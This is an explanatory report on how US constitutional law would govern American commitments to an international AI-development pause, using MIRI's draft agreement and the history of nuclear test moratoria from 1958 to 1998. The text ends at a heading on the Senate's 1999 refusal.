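# The US Constitution, presidential discretion and American commitments to an international AI pause

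## How the United States makes, applies and leaves international agreements

An international AI pause would be an agreement among governments to halt or cap the development of AI systems beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. No such agreement is in force. American companies build many of the most capable systems, so any government considering a pause would want to know how far it could rely on an American promise. That depends on American law as well as intentions. The Constitution divides power over foreign commitments between the president and Congress. A president may sincerely promise a pause and still lack the votes to join it, the statutes to impose it on companies, or any way to bind the next president to it.

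Each of those gaps matches a test of a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can reasonably expect a country to keep once keeping it becomes burdensome. The tests are whether the country can enter the agreement with every approval its law requires, whether it can enforce the agreement at home against companies and state governments that did not sign it, and whether it will stay in the agreement through elections and changes of mind. Passing one test does little to help a country pass the others. The law also treats them separately. *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes distinct rules, some international and some domestic, for entering, performing and leaving a treaty.

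### Four forms of agreement

In international law, a "treaty" is any legally binding agreement between countries. In American law, as the U.S. Senate's 2001 reference study explains, the word covers only agreements that go through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. Every other binding agreement is an "executive agreement", even if both houses of Congress voted for it. Both kinds bind the United States equally under international law.

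| Form | Who must approve | Binding in international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | UN climate convention (1992) |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority in each house, before or after the negotiation | Yes | North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Sole executive agreement | President alone | Yes | Settlement of the 1979–1981 hostage crisis with Iran |
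| Political commitment | President alone | No | Iran nuclear deal (2015) |

For an Article II treaty, the president's negotiators settle the text, the president sends it to the Senate, and the Foreign Relations Committee decides whether to send it to the full chamber. Final approval needs two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, that is 67, so 34 can block a treaty. Earlier votes mostly need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). These include votes on reservations, which are conditions that change what the United States owes and that the other parties must accept. The Senate could therefore approve a pause treaty with changes that would require the other governments to agree again.

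The Senate rarely votes a treaty down. The Treaty of Versailles failed in March 1920 with 49 senators in favor and 35 against, seven votes short, and the U.S. Senate study counts only three definitive rejections between then and 2000. Senators more often leave an unpopular treaty in committee, where it can stay indefinitely without a vote because treaties, unlike bills, do not expire at the end of a two-year Congress. The Senate has approved without conditions the vast majority of the treaties it received, though presidents presumably hold back some that they expect to fail.

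Congress approves a congressional-executive agreement through ordinary legislation instead of a two-thirds Senate vote. In the most visible version, the president negotiates first and both houses then approve the result by simple majority. *Laws as Treaties* gives the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization agreement as examples. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so this method often requires about seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, rather than sixteen fewer, and the House must approve the agreement too. Congress has approved some arms control measures this way, and the U.S. Senate study treats the method as constitutionally well established.

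Far more often, Congress authorizes a type of agreement in advance and never votes on the text. It did so as early as 1792, when it let the Postmaster General arrange the exchange of mail with foreign countries. The legal authority for such an agreement can be weak. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) examines 5,689 memos from 1989 to 2017, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the State Department told Congress the legal basis of each executive agreement. Fewer than half cited a law that clearly and expressly authorized a binding agreement, and almost a fifth cited only laws that, in the three scholars' assessment, gave no support at all. An agreement "authorized by Congress" may thus rest on a recorded vote on its text or on a government lawyer's reading of an old statute. Companies that stood to lose a great deal from a pause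 would have strong reason to challenge the second kind of authority in court.

Presidents can also make binding agreements under an earlier treaty. In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld one with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over American troops, partly because the Senate had known of the plan when it approved the underlying security treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). If a pause treaty left technical details for later, such as a compute threshold (a limit on the computation used to train a model), presidents would probably settle them through agreements of this kind. Those agreements would have a stronger legal basis if the Senate knew they were planned when it approved the treaty.

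A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote. Presidents have used such agreements to arrange ceasefires and prisoner exchanges, recognize foreign governments and settle financial claims against them. Hathaway and colleagues argue that this power is substantially narrower than the treaty power, since otherwise a president could always skip the Senate. They point out that the Supreme Court has called even the power to settle claims "narrow and strictly limited". Administrations interpret the power to make sole executive agreements more broadly. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department has cited Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and a joint fund for Ukraine's reconstruction, without explaining how far that authority reaches.

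Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer under President Obama, went further. He defended an anti-counterfeiting agreement with a version of the theory that a president may make an agreement without specific authorization if it complements existing federal law. Even if the theory is sound, it offers little support for an AI pause unless Congress has already regulated the training of AI models.

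A political commitment carries moral and political weight but creates no obligation under international law, and a president can make one without asking Congress. Hollis (2026) writes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that governments can conclude such deals quickly but can usually also end them immediately without legal sanction. A multilateral political commitment already covers the responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

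### How often presidents use each form

Early presidents relied mainly on treaties. American Foreign Relations' *Treaties Definitions* counts 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements between 1789 and 1840, but 139 treaties and 1,950 executive agreements between 1940 and 1955. Hathaway and colleagues report that only about 6 percent of American international agreements from the late 1930s to the end of the Obama administration were Article II treaties. The rest were executive agreements of one kind or another.

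Most of the agreements in that 94 percent had a basis in statute and were not made by presidents acting alone. A 1984 Senate study, which American Foreign Relations cites, classified about 88 percent of the agreements from 1946 to 1972 as based on statute, 6 percent as treaties and 6 percent as sole executive agreements.

The share of agreements made as treaties varies from year to year. *U.S. Treaty-Making By the Numbers* (2006), on the law blog Opinio Juris, lists 3 treaties among 151 agreements in 2001 and 22 among 310 in 2005. The number of treaties that presidents send to the Senate has fallen more steadily, from about 23 a year under Clinton to 12 under George W. Bush and 5 under Obama. Trump sent 5 in total during his first three and a half years in office.

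The newest count includes significant political commitments as well as binding agreements, because the State Department has had to report such commitments to Congress since 2023. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found 311 agreements and commitments between October 2023 and March 2025. By Hollis's account, 88 of them, or 28 percent, were nonbinding. The real share is almost certainly higher, because the reporting law exempts nonbinding deals that rest on military or intelligence authority. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* reports that the Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit.

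All these counts give a postal arrangement the same weight as an arms treaty, and many executive agreements are routine. The 94 percent figure establishes that a president has lawful alternatives to winning the votes of 67 senators, but it is much weaker evidence that any of them would be enough for a measure that shuts down part of an industry.

### Binding abroad, enforceable at home

An agreement can bind the United States toward its partners even if an American judge will not apply it against an American company. A self-executing treaty is domestic law from the day it enters into force. Courts cannot apply any other treaty until Congress passes implementing legislation, an ordinary statute that turns the international obligation into domestic law. The text of a treaty does not always settle whether it needs such a statute. The executive branch usually decides, and courts sometimes do.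 The Senate can also attach a statement that certain provisions are not self-executing, or tell the president to complete ratification only after Congress has passed the necessary law.

An AI pause would almost certainly need a statute. The U.S. Senate study lists criminal penalties and the spending of public money among the subjects that clearly require action by Congress. A serious pause would probably involve both, with penalties for companies that train forbidden models and a budget for inspectors. So even a treaty that won 67 votes in the Senate would then need legislation passed by the House as well. A congressional-executive agreement would be simpler, since a single bill could approve the agreement and set the penalties. A sole executive agreement is the weakest option, because courts have indicated that it can override conflicting state law but probably not an earlier act of Congress.

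Legislation does not make the commitment permanent either. Treaties and federal statutes have equal rank in American law. When a self-executing treaty and a statute conflict, courts first try to reconcile them and, if that fails, apply whichever came later, under what is called the later-in-time rule. Suppose the Senate approves a pause treaty, Congress enacts penalties for violations a year later, and after the next election a new Congress passes a law that expressly permits the training runs the treaty forbids. Judges would follow the newest law. The United States would still be a party to the treaty, bound by it internationally and in breach of it, but its partners would have to press their complaint through diplomacy.

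### Who controls what

The Senate can refuse a treaty or attach conditions to it, and both houses together can pass, fund or repeal the laws that carry an agreement out. Congress has also sometimes barred presidents from joining certain types of agreement without Senate consent or a statute. It has less control over agreements that it authorizes in advance. It used to reserve a right to cancel many of these by a vote of one or both houses, until the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. Congress then rewrote many of the statutes, and Hathaway and colleagues observe that the president kept the power they granted but Congress lost its check on it. Congress now relies heavily on the State Department's reports, and GAO found that nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments in its audit reached Congress late.

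Courts decide what a treaty means as domestic law and whether the president had authority for an agreement, if someone with the right to sue brings a case. They have been lenient with presidents. The Supreme Court has ruled on sole executive agreements four times, and each of those agreements was linked to an independent presidential power. Judges decline to rule on many foreign-policy disputes, either because they find that the plaintiffs have suffered no personal injury or because they think the president and Congress should settle the question. A company facing penalties for training a model should be able to show an injury easily, so courts might scrutinize a pause more than they do most agreements.

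State governments have no vote on any of the four forms. The framers gave the Senate its role partly to protect the states, and a state's two senators are still its only formal voice. A self-executing treaty or a valid federal statute preempts, or displaces, conflicting state law. Without one, states can often follow their own law, as Texas did when it won *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008, although the president wanted it to comply with an international court's judgment. States can also keep pursuing an agreement's goals after the United States withdraws. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel 2026) notes that many states have committed to the targets of the 2015 Paris climate agreement regardless of federal policy.

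The president alone decides whether to negotiate, what to offer and whether to sign. A president can sign a treaty and never send it to the Senate, or decline to ratify it even after the Senate consents, because ratification is the president's act. George Washington tried to involve the Senate before a treaty was finished. In August 1789 he went to the Senate chamber for advice on a treaty with Native nations in the South, lost his temper when someone proposed sending his questions to a committee, and by one later account left saying he would be damned if he ever went there again. He continued to consult senators in writing, but presidents soon began routinely presenting the Senate with a finished text.

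The executive branch also interprets agreements from day to day and does much of the enforcing. Inspectors and prosecutors answer to the president, so even if Congress had written a pause into law, enforcement could weaken under a president who disliked it, without any vote or announcement.

The Constitution has no rule on leaving treaties. Over the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to withdraw from them on their own, and no court has settled whether Congress can forbid it. Bradley and Goldsmith (2018), in *Presidential Control Over International Law*, conclude that presidents have come to dominate making, interpreting and ending American commitments. If that is right, an agreement's form affects how long it takes to leave more than whether a determined president can leave. A president can usually drop a political commitment the same day, whereas leaving the North Atlantic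 Treaty or the UN climate convention takes a year from formal notice.

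## A draft agreement to halt superintelligence, and the American law it would need

One of the most detailed draft agreements for an AI pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe if companies build it with present methods. In November 2025, its technical governance team published the draft's fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. The team wants the halt to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. It also wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was yet worried enough to agree to the draft.

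Most of the articles would require each government to stop people and companies within its borders from doing something. In the United States, that could mean passing a criminal law, searching a building, buying property or blocking a publication, and the Constitution treats each differently.

### The duties, in order

Article I bans the development and deployment of superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

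Article IV sets those limits in floating-point operations, the steps of arithmetic that make up a training run. A company could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10²³, because many models already exceed the main limit and some are freely available to modify.

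These limits are low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The cap is thus less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose computation as the measure because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low partly because training methods keep improving. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the cap would achieve what now takes about 80 times as much computation.

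Articles V to VII deal with chips. They cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every larger cluster, register it and make sure it is in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The international body would also monitor chip factories, approve sales and transfers, and continuously check what the chips are doing. If its inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

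Limiting computation alone would not stop progress, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that companies could still train. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more powerful or efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Where it bans research outright, it also bans funding, teaching and publishing that research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

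Article X adds challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the draft's Executive Council must first agree by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. A MIRI article on such countries also proposes banning imports of their AI services, and argues that researchers who move there to do forbidden work should risk arrest. If someone appeared to be building superintelligence, Article XII would permit sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. Those measures could also target members of the agreement.

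Under Article XV, a country could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice (Finke recommends 4) and spend that time giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

### The American powers behind each duty

Scher and colleagues do not match these duties to American legal powers. On general constitutional principles, they divide roughly as follows.

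| Duty | American power it would call on | Hardest legal point |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence (Articles I–II) | New statute with criminal penalties | A criminal law must tell people what it forbids, and a court may refuse to presume that anyone who exceeds a limit intends to build superintelligence. |
| Training limits (IV) | New statute and a licensing agency | A Chinese official could deny an American company permission to train a model on American soil. |
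| Chip registration, consolidation and production (V–VI) | New statute and spending | The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and owners would argue that a forced move or shutdown is a taking. |
| Monitoring and challenge inspections (VII, X) | Searches of private premises, under a new statute | The Fourth Amendment restricts searches without a warrant, and inspectors would have only 24 hours to obtain one. |
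| Research restrictions (VIII–IX) | Limits on publication and teaching, under a new statute | Courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance, because of the First Amendment. |
| Budget of the international body (III) | Spending | Congress must appropriate the money and could decline to do so in any year. |
| Pressure on non-parties (VI, XII) | Existing executive authority over exports, sanctions and visas | The main sanctions statute exempts most published information, so it may not stop Americans from sharing research abroad. |
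| Attacks on forbidden projects (XII) | Use of force | A promise to other governments does not replace authorization from Congress. |
| Withdrawal (XV) | Presidential notice, then a statute and spending | A president may be able to give notice alone but could hardly dismantle privately owned data centers without Congress. |

Presidents already have much of the authority they would need to pressure non-parties, and they claim some power to use force on their own. Almost everything else would require Congress to act.

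The legal basis for inspections is stronger than it may appear. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. Congress can evidently make constant inspection a condition of doing business in a dangerous industry. But those inspectors are American officials who enforce American statutes, and the companies they watch chose to enter a licensed trade. A university department with 17 chips made no such choice, so a foreign inspector there would present a court with a harder case than one at a frontier company's data center.

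Most arms control covers property that governments own, but private companies own most American AI chips. For limits below existing levels, Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, under which governments scrapped their own warships and phased out their own warheads. They suggest that the government could take chips through eminent domain, its power to acquire private property for public use at a fair price. At $500,000 for 16 chips, a data center with 100,000 H100s holds about $3 billion of chips. The government would owe far less than that if owners kept their chips and could still run existing models on them, though it might owe a great deal if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing and ordered a long shutdown.

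Limits on publication are the part of the draft most likely to fail in an American court. The closest precedent Scher and colleagues cite is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. They concede that the courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have ruled on it in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the design principles of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. AI research would be harder to defend as a secret than bomb design because companies and universities have published so much of it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting the publication and funding of research, but the US government can stop funding a line of research far more easily than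 it can forbid people to write about it.

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, presidents may not treat a treaty as authority to send troops into hostilities unless Congress has passed legislation that specifically grants that authority. Article XII would therefore give a president an argument under international law for striking a foreign data center, but no new power under American law. Its parties also promise not to treat another party's "measured" protective action as a provocation, and not to retaliate. Senators would probably spend more time on that promise than on any training threshold. If China sabotaged an American data center on credible evidence of a forbidden training run, the United States would have agreed in advance to accept the sabotage, subject to a later review by a council on which China has a veto.

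In the modern practice that Bradley and Goldsmith describe, a president could announce a withdrawal without asking anyone. But the draft's withdrawal article would require the government to remove or disable the country's large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, most of which belong to companies. A president who wanted to leave in order to resume training would have no interest in asking Congress for a law to do that. The president would probably leave in breach of the agreement, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to respond under Article XII.

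### Changing the limits and stopping a run

The draft gives day-to-day control to a new international organization, the Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General whom the Executive Council appoints. It could propose changes to the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that the rules cover, and the boundaries of restricted research. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could impose a change immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The body could also order a pause in a single training run, or in a class of runs, until it judged them safe.

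This flexibility is justified because, if the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a threshold that parties can change only by renegotiation will soon be too high. However, it creates a problem for American law that none of the other duties raises. Congress can vote on a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, but it cannot vote in advance on a number that an international official will choose later.

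Suppose Congress makes it a crime to exceed the agreement's limit, and the Director-General lowers that limit to 10²³ operations while a company is halfway through an approved run of 5×10²³. If the new limit automatically becomes American law, the company commits a crime by continuing, even though no American official adopted the rule and American courts may be unable to review it. If it does not, the company can lawfully finish the run, but the United States is immediately in breach of the agreement. Courts are likely to decide that the new limit does not automatically become American law. A federal appeals court has already declined to treat later decisions under the ozone treaty as enforceable American law.

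Congress could reduce the problem by directing a federal agency to issue each change as a federal regulation. American officials would then make the rule, and companies could challenge it in court. But agencies usually take months to issue regulations, because they must publish a proposal and consider comments, while an emergency change lasts only thirty days. The statute would therefore have to let the agency act almost at once and allow companies to object afterward. An American agency would likewise have to issue the order that binds a company to stop a particular run.

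The American veto answers part of the objection. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 countries decide most matters by majority, so other governments could have tightened the rules on American companies over American opposition. The November 2025 draft lets each Executive Council member veto the technical body's decisions. It is less clear whether one member could use that veto to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days end.

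An American representative on the Council, however, would answer to the president, not Congress. A president could, with Beijing's agreement, tighten a limit that Congress had approved, or loosen it until little of the pause was left. Amendments to the agreement itself would also take effect as soon as the Council reached consensus, whereas the Senate ordinarily expects to vote on amendments to a treaty. Congress could write a range into the implementing statute, so that the executive branch could accept any threshold between, say, 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations but would need a new law to go outside that range.

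A US veto also wouldn't help a company that is waiting for permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the United States could not make a Chinese inspector approve one. The later draft also lacks the earlier version's rule that a company could proceed if it heard nothing for 30 days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer.

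### Legal form, ratification and enforcement

The November 2025 draft replaced the word "treaty" with "agreement", but Scher and colleagues do not say which form they intend it to take under American law. They also do not discuss whether a president should seek 67 votes in the Senate or a majority in each house. Several deadlines run from the day the agreement enters into force, yet no article explains how a country ratifies it or how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect.

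The choice would matter less than usual for the core of the draft, since the House would have to pass a statute either way. A treaty might still appeal to China as a sign of broader American support.

Scher and colleagues expect that, in practice, separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. One agreement created the International Atomic Energy Agency, another banned the spread of the weapons, and others reduced the American and Soviet arsenals. A president could then choose a suitable legal form for each part of an AI pause, for example by asking Congress to approve the training ban while exchanging information under an executive agreement. But a later president could also abandon the parts one at a time.

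The draft's most explicit provisions on domestic enforcement concern research. Article IX requires each government to create or empower an agency that can punish forbidden research, and to enact or amend any statutes needed to do so. An American court would probably read that requirement as a sign that the article is not self-executing. For the chip rules, Scher and colleagues cite two cases in which Congress passed laws to make private industry comply with a treaty: the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amendments to the Clean Air Act that banned chemicals covered by the ozone treaty. They expect enforcement to combine existing powers, such as export controls, with new ones.

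The draft agreement has no article covering a legislature that refuses to pass the required laws or later repeals them. It gives companies no right to appeal a refused training run, because only governments can use the dispute procedure. It also does not mention US state governments, although a state might want to protect a data center that employs its residents or keep stricter rules of its own.

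MIRI's staff wrote in the notes to the earlier version that they were not policymakers and were "not well-versed in international law". According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both the House and the Senate had asked for concrete legislative proposals. The draft sets out what the United States should promise, but those members would still need an American bill to carry out those promises.

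### What a president could do alone

Scher and colleagues also describe reaching their agreement in stages, the first two of which amount to a much less demanding deal. The American and Chinese leaders would declare that neither country will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two governments would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs. The annual reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location of data centers, but not its algorithms or the trained model. Another of their proposals, a federal team that assesses AI models, could add testing to the deal.

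A president could do much of this without a vote in Congress. The pledge on cyberattacks covers the president's own armed forces and intelligence agencies. Diplomats can set up a hotline. Federal staff can use existing budgets to test models that companies volunteer, and the government can tell China about systems it runs itself. A political commitment would be enough for all of these, and would avoid a dispute over the president's authority to make a binding agreement.

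Giving notice of private training runs is harder. The government can give notice only if it knows that a run is coming, so companies would have to report their plans, either voluntarily or because a law required it. How far existing statutes allow a president to demand such reports is contested. Even when companies cooperate, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authorization. A company could consent to the government sharing the date and size of a planned run with China. If it refused, a president would need a statute that clearly allowed the disclosure.

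| Duty | Lighter agreement | Can the president act alone? | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Advance notice of large runs | Yes, if companies cooperate | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²² |
| Testing | Federal tests of volunteered models | Yes, within existing budgets | International tests that the technical body can require |
| Chips | Limited exchange of data | Partly | Registration, consolidation and continuous monitoring |
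| Research | Voluntary standards and joint safety work | Mostly | Prohibition with penalties |
| Military and cyber conduct | Pledge not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks | Yes | Protective actions, including force |

The lighter agreement would not require any company to train a smaller model. It could still make a later pause easier to agree on, because the two governments would learn where large clusters are and test ways to verify how their owners use them. In the notes to the earlier treaty, MIRI's staff were skeptical of smaller first steps because they thought governments might wait too long for the danger to become clear. The later report accepts a staged approach as closer to how countries have reached arms control agreements.

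A president would find it hard to proceed without Congress at the third stage, when the two governments would negotiate the training ban, the chip rules and the limits on research. Before then, a president can keep most American promises by directing federal employees, but a training ban would also have to bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

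## Pauses in nuclear testing: presidents, scientists and the Senate since 1958

Every president since Eisenhower has had to decide whether the United States should conduct explosive nuclear tests, and together they have tried most of the legal forms an AI pause could take. Eisenhower stopped testing on his own authority. Kennedy won the Senate's consent to a treaty banning some tests, Congress restricted the rest by statute under George H. W. Bush, and the Senate rejected Clinton's treaty to ban them all. The rules for making treaties stayed the same, so the different results must have come from the presidents, the senators, the advice they heard and the behavior of other countries.

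The federal government carries out every American nuclear test, so a halt to testing, unlike an AI pause, does not need to bind any company.

| Years | What held back American tests | Who could end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1961 | Eisenhower's public promise | The president | Tests resumed in September 1961, two weeks after Soviet tests did |
| 1963 to now | Limited Test Ban Treaty | In modern practice the president, on three months' notice | Still in force, but tests moved underground |
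| 1992–1998 | An act of Congress | Congress, or any foreign test after September 1996 | India's tests in May 1998 met the condition for lifting the ban |
| 1998 to now | Presidential policy | The president | No American nuclear explosion as of October 2026 |

### Eisenhower's moratorium, 1958 to 1961

During his first five years as president, Eisenhower heard about nuclear testing mainly from the people who ran the weapons program. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the bombs, and he opposed a test ban. In June 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had founded the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, told Eisenhower that a few more years of tests would produce hydrogen bombs with very little fallout.

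After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser, James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and moved a committee of outside scientists into the White House. He now had scientific advice from outside the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. In April 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee told him that a ban would on balance favor the United States, which was ahead in warhead design and would probably stay ahead if both sides stopped testing. The Pentagon and the Commission disagreed.

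Washington and Moscow agreed to study first whether a test ban could work, given that either side might cheat. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect and usually identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit places where the instruments could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. But the experts had very little data on underground tests, because the United States had conducted only one fully contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test the year before.

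The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when negotiations on a treaty would begin, and to renew the suspension annually if the talks made progress. He did not ask Congress and signed nothing with Moscow. The Americans hurried through a final series of tests in Nevada, the Soviets tested twice more in the first days of November, and then both countries stopped, as did Britain.

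Those last Nevada tests damaged the case for a treaty. They produced weaker seismic waves than the Geneva experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes each year would look like explosions of a given size. Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist who shared Teller's doubts about a ban, then showed theoretically that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in the middle of a very large cavity, a method called decoupling. The explosion would push on the cavity walls without crushing them, which could cut the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. Hans Bethe, who sat on Eisenhower's committee and wanted a ban, checked the theory, found it sound, and had to explain it to Soviet scientists in Geneva. He doubted that anyone could dig such a cavity in secret.

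Bethe and Teller therefore agreed on much of the physics. They disagreed about how much undetected cheating the United States could accept, and physicists have no more authority on that question than senators do. But anyone who opposed a treaty could now cite a famous scientist in support.

Eisenhower responded in February 1960 by proposing a narrower ban, which would cover tests in the atmosphere and under water, plus underground tests large enough for seismologists to identify. He had let his formal promise not to test expire at the end of 1959, saying that the United States would announce any new test in advance, but he ordered none. The talks lost momentum in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

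Kennedy inherited a pause that no document required. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed him to resume testing in the summer of 1961. A panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent technical need to resume, and Kennedy waited. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1 and tested dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed on September 15. Neither side broke a legal obligation by resuming. A series on the Soviet scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly preparing theirs while the moratorium still held.

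### The treaty of 1963 and its price

By early 1963, talks on a full ban had stalled over inspections. The United States wanted about seven a year, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. That summer the two sides dropped underground tests from the deal. Each could monitor the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans from outside the other's territory, so the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, required no inspectors and no way to detect explosions muffled in underground cavities, the problem Latter had raised.

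Teller opposed the treaty anyway, telling senators that without tests in the atmosphere, American engineers could not learn how to defend the country against missiles. The heads of the two main weapons laboratories disagreed with each other. John Foster of Livermore opposed the treaty and Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported it, so a senator could find a qualified expert to back either vote.

The Joint Chiefs had more influence, and they attached four conditions to their support. The government had to run an aggressive program of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories well staffed, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere at short notice, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. The second and third conditions responded directly to 1961, when the Soviets had been ready to resume testing and the Americans had not. Kennedy put his commitments in a letter to Senate leaders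 two weeks before the vote. He also had the support of Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat whom *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, describes as a crucial endorser. The Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, with about three-quarters of the Republicans who voted in favor.

The safeguards had a lasting effect. Kennedy's treaty ended most of the fallout from American testing, but he had also promised to keep testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, and roughly 700 of them came after the treaty.

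Later presidents found it hard to end underground testing. Nixon and Ford signed treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the Senate did not approve them until 1990. Carter preferred to negotiate a complete ban, but pulled back when agreement seemed near. The Congressional Research Service (2003) attributes his retreat to arguments that the country needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had made that case to him in person in 1978. Reagan doubted that the United States could verify compliance with even the two 150-kiloton treaties and opened talks on stricter verification. The Senate approved both treaties 98 to 0 after those talks added stricter verification terms.

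### Congress imposes a halt in 1992

The next halt came from Congress. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992. With the Cold War over, the military needed fewer new warheads. Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, attached a moratorium to an annual energy and water spending bill. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the amendment banned all tests before July 1, 1993, and set conditions for later ones. It allowed at most 15, and none after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested first.

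The Senate passed the amendment by 55 votes to 40, according to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. A treaty with the same support would have fallen nine votes short. Bush objected strongly to the amendment, but the bill also funded a giant particle collider in Texas, his home state, and he signed it on October 2. The most recent American nuclear explosion, code-named Divider, had taken place nine days earlier, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (2005). This is the only time Congress has forced a halt to testing on a president who did not want one, and it did so with an ordinary majority and a bill he was unwilling to veto.

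In July 1993 Clinton decided not to conduct the tests the law still allowed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), he conceded that testing had advantages for safety and reliability, but he thought the existing weapons were safe and reliable enough and that new tests would do too much diplomatic harm. Instead, he gave the laboratories a program called stockpile stewardship, which checks aging warheads using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

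Clinton consulted scientists again in 1995, when officials disagreed over whether a worldwide ban should permit very small explosions. JASON, a group of independent advisers, concluded that such tests would add little to what scientists could learn from the stewardship program. Clinton chose a ban on explosions of any size. He also announced six safeguards, modeled on Kennedy's, including a promise to consider withdrawing if the laboratories could no longer vouch for a critical weapon.

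### The Senate refuses in 1999

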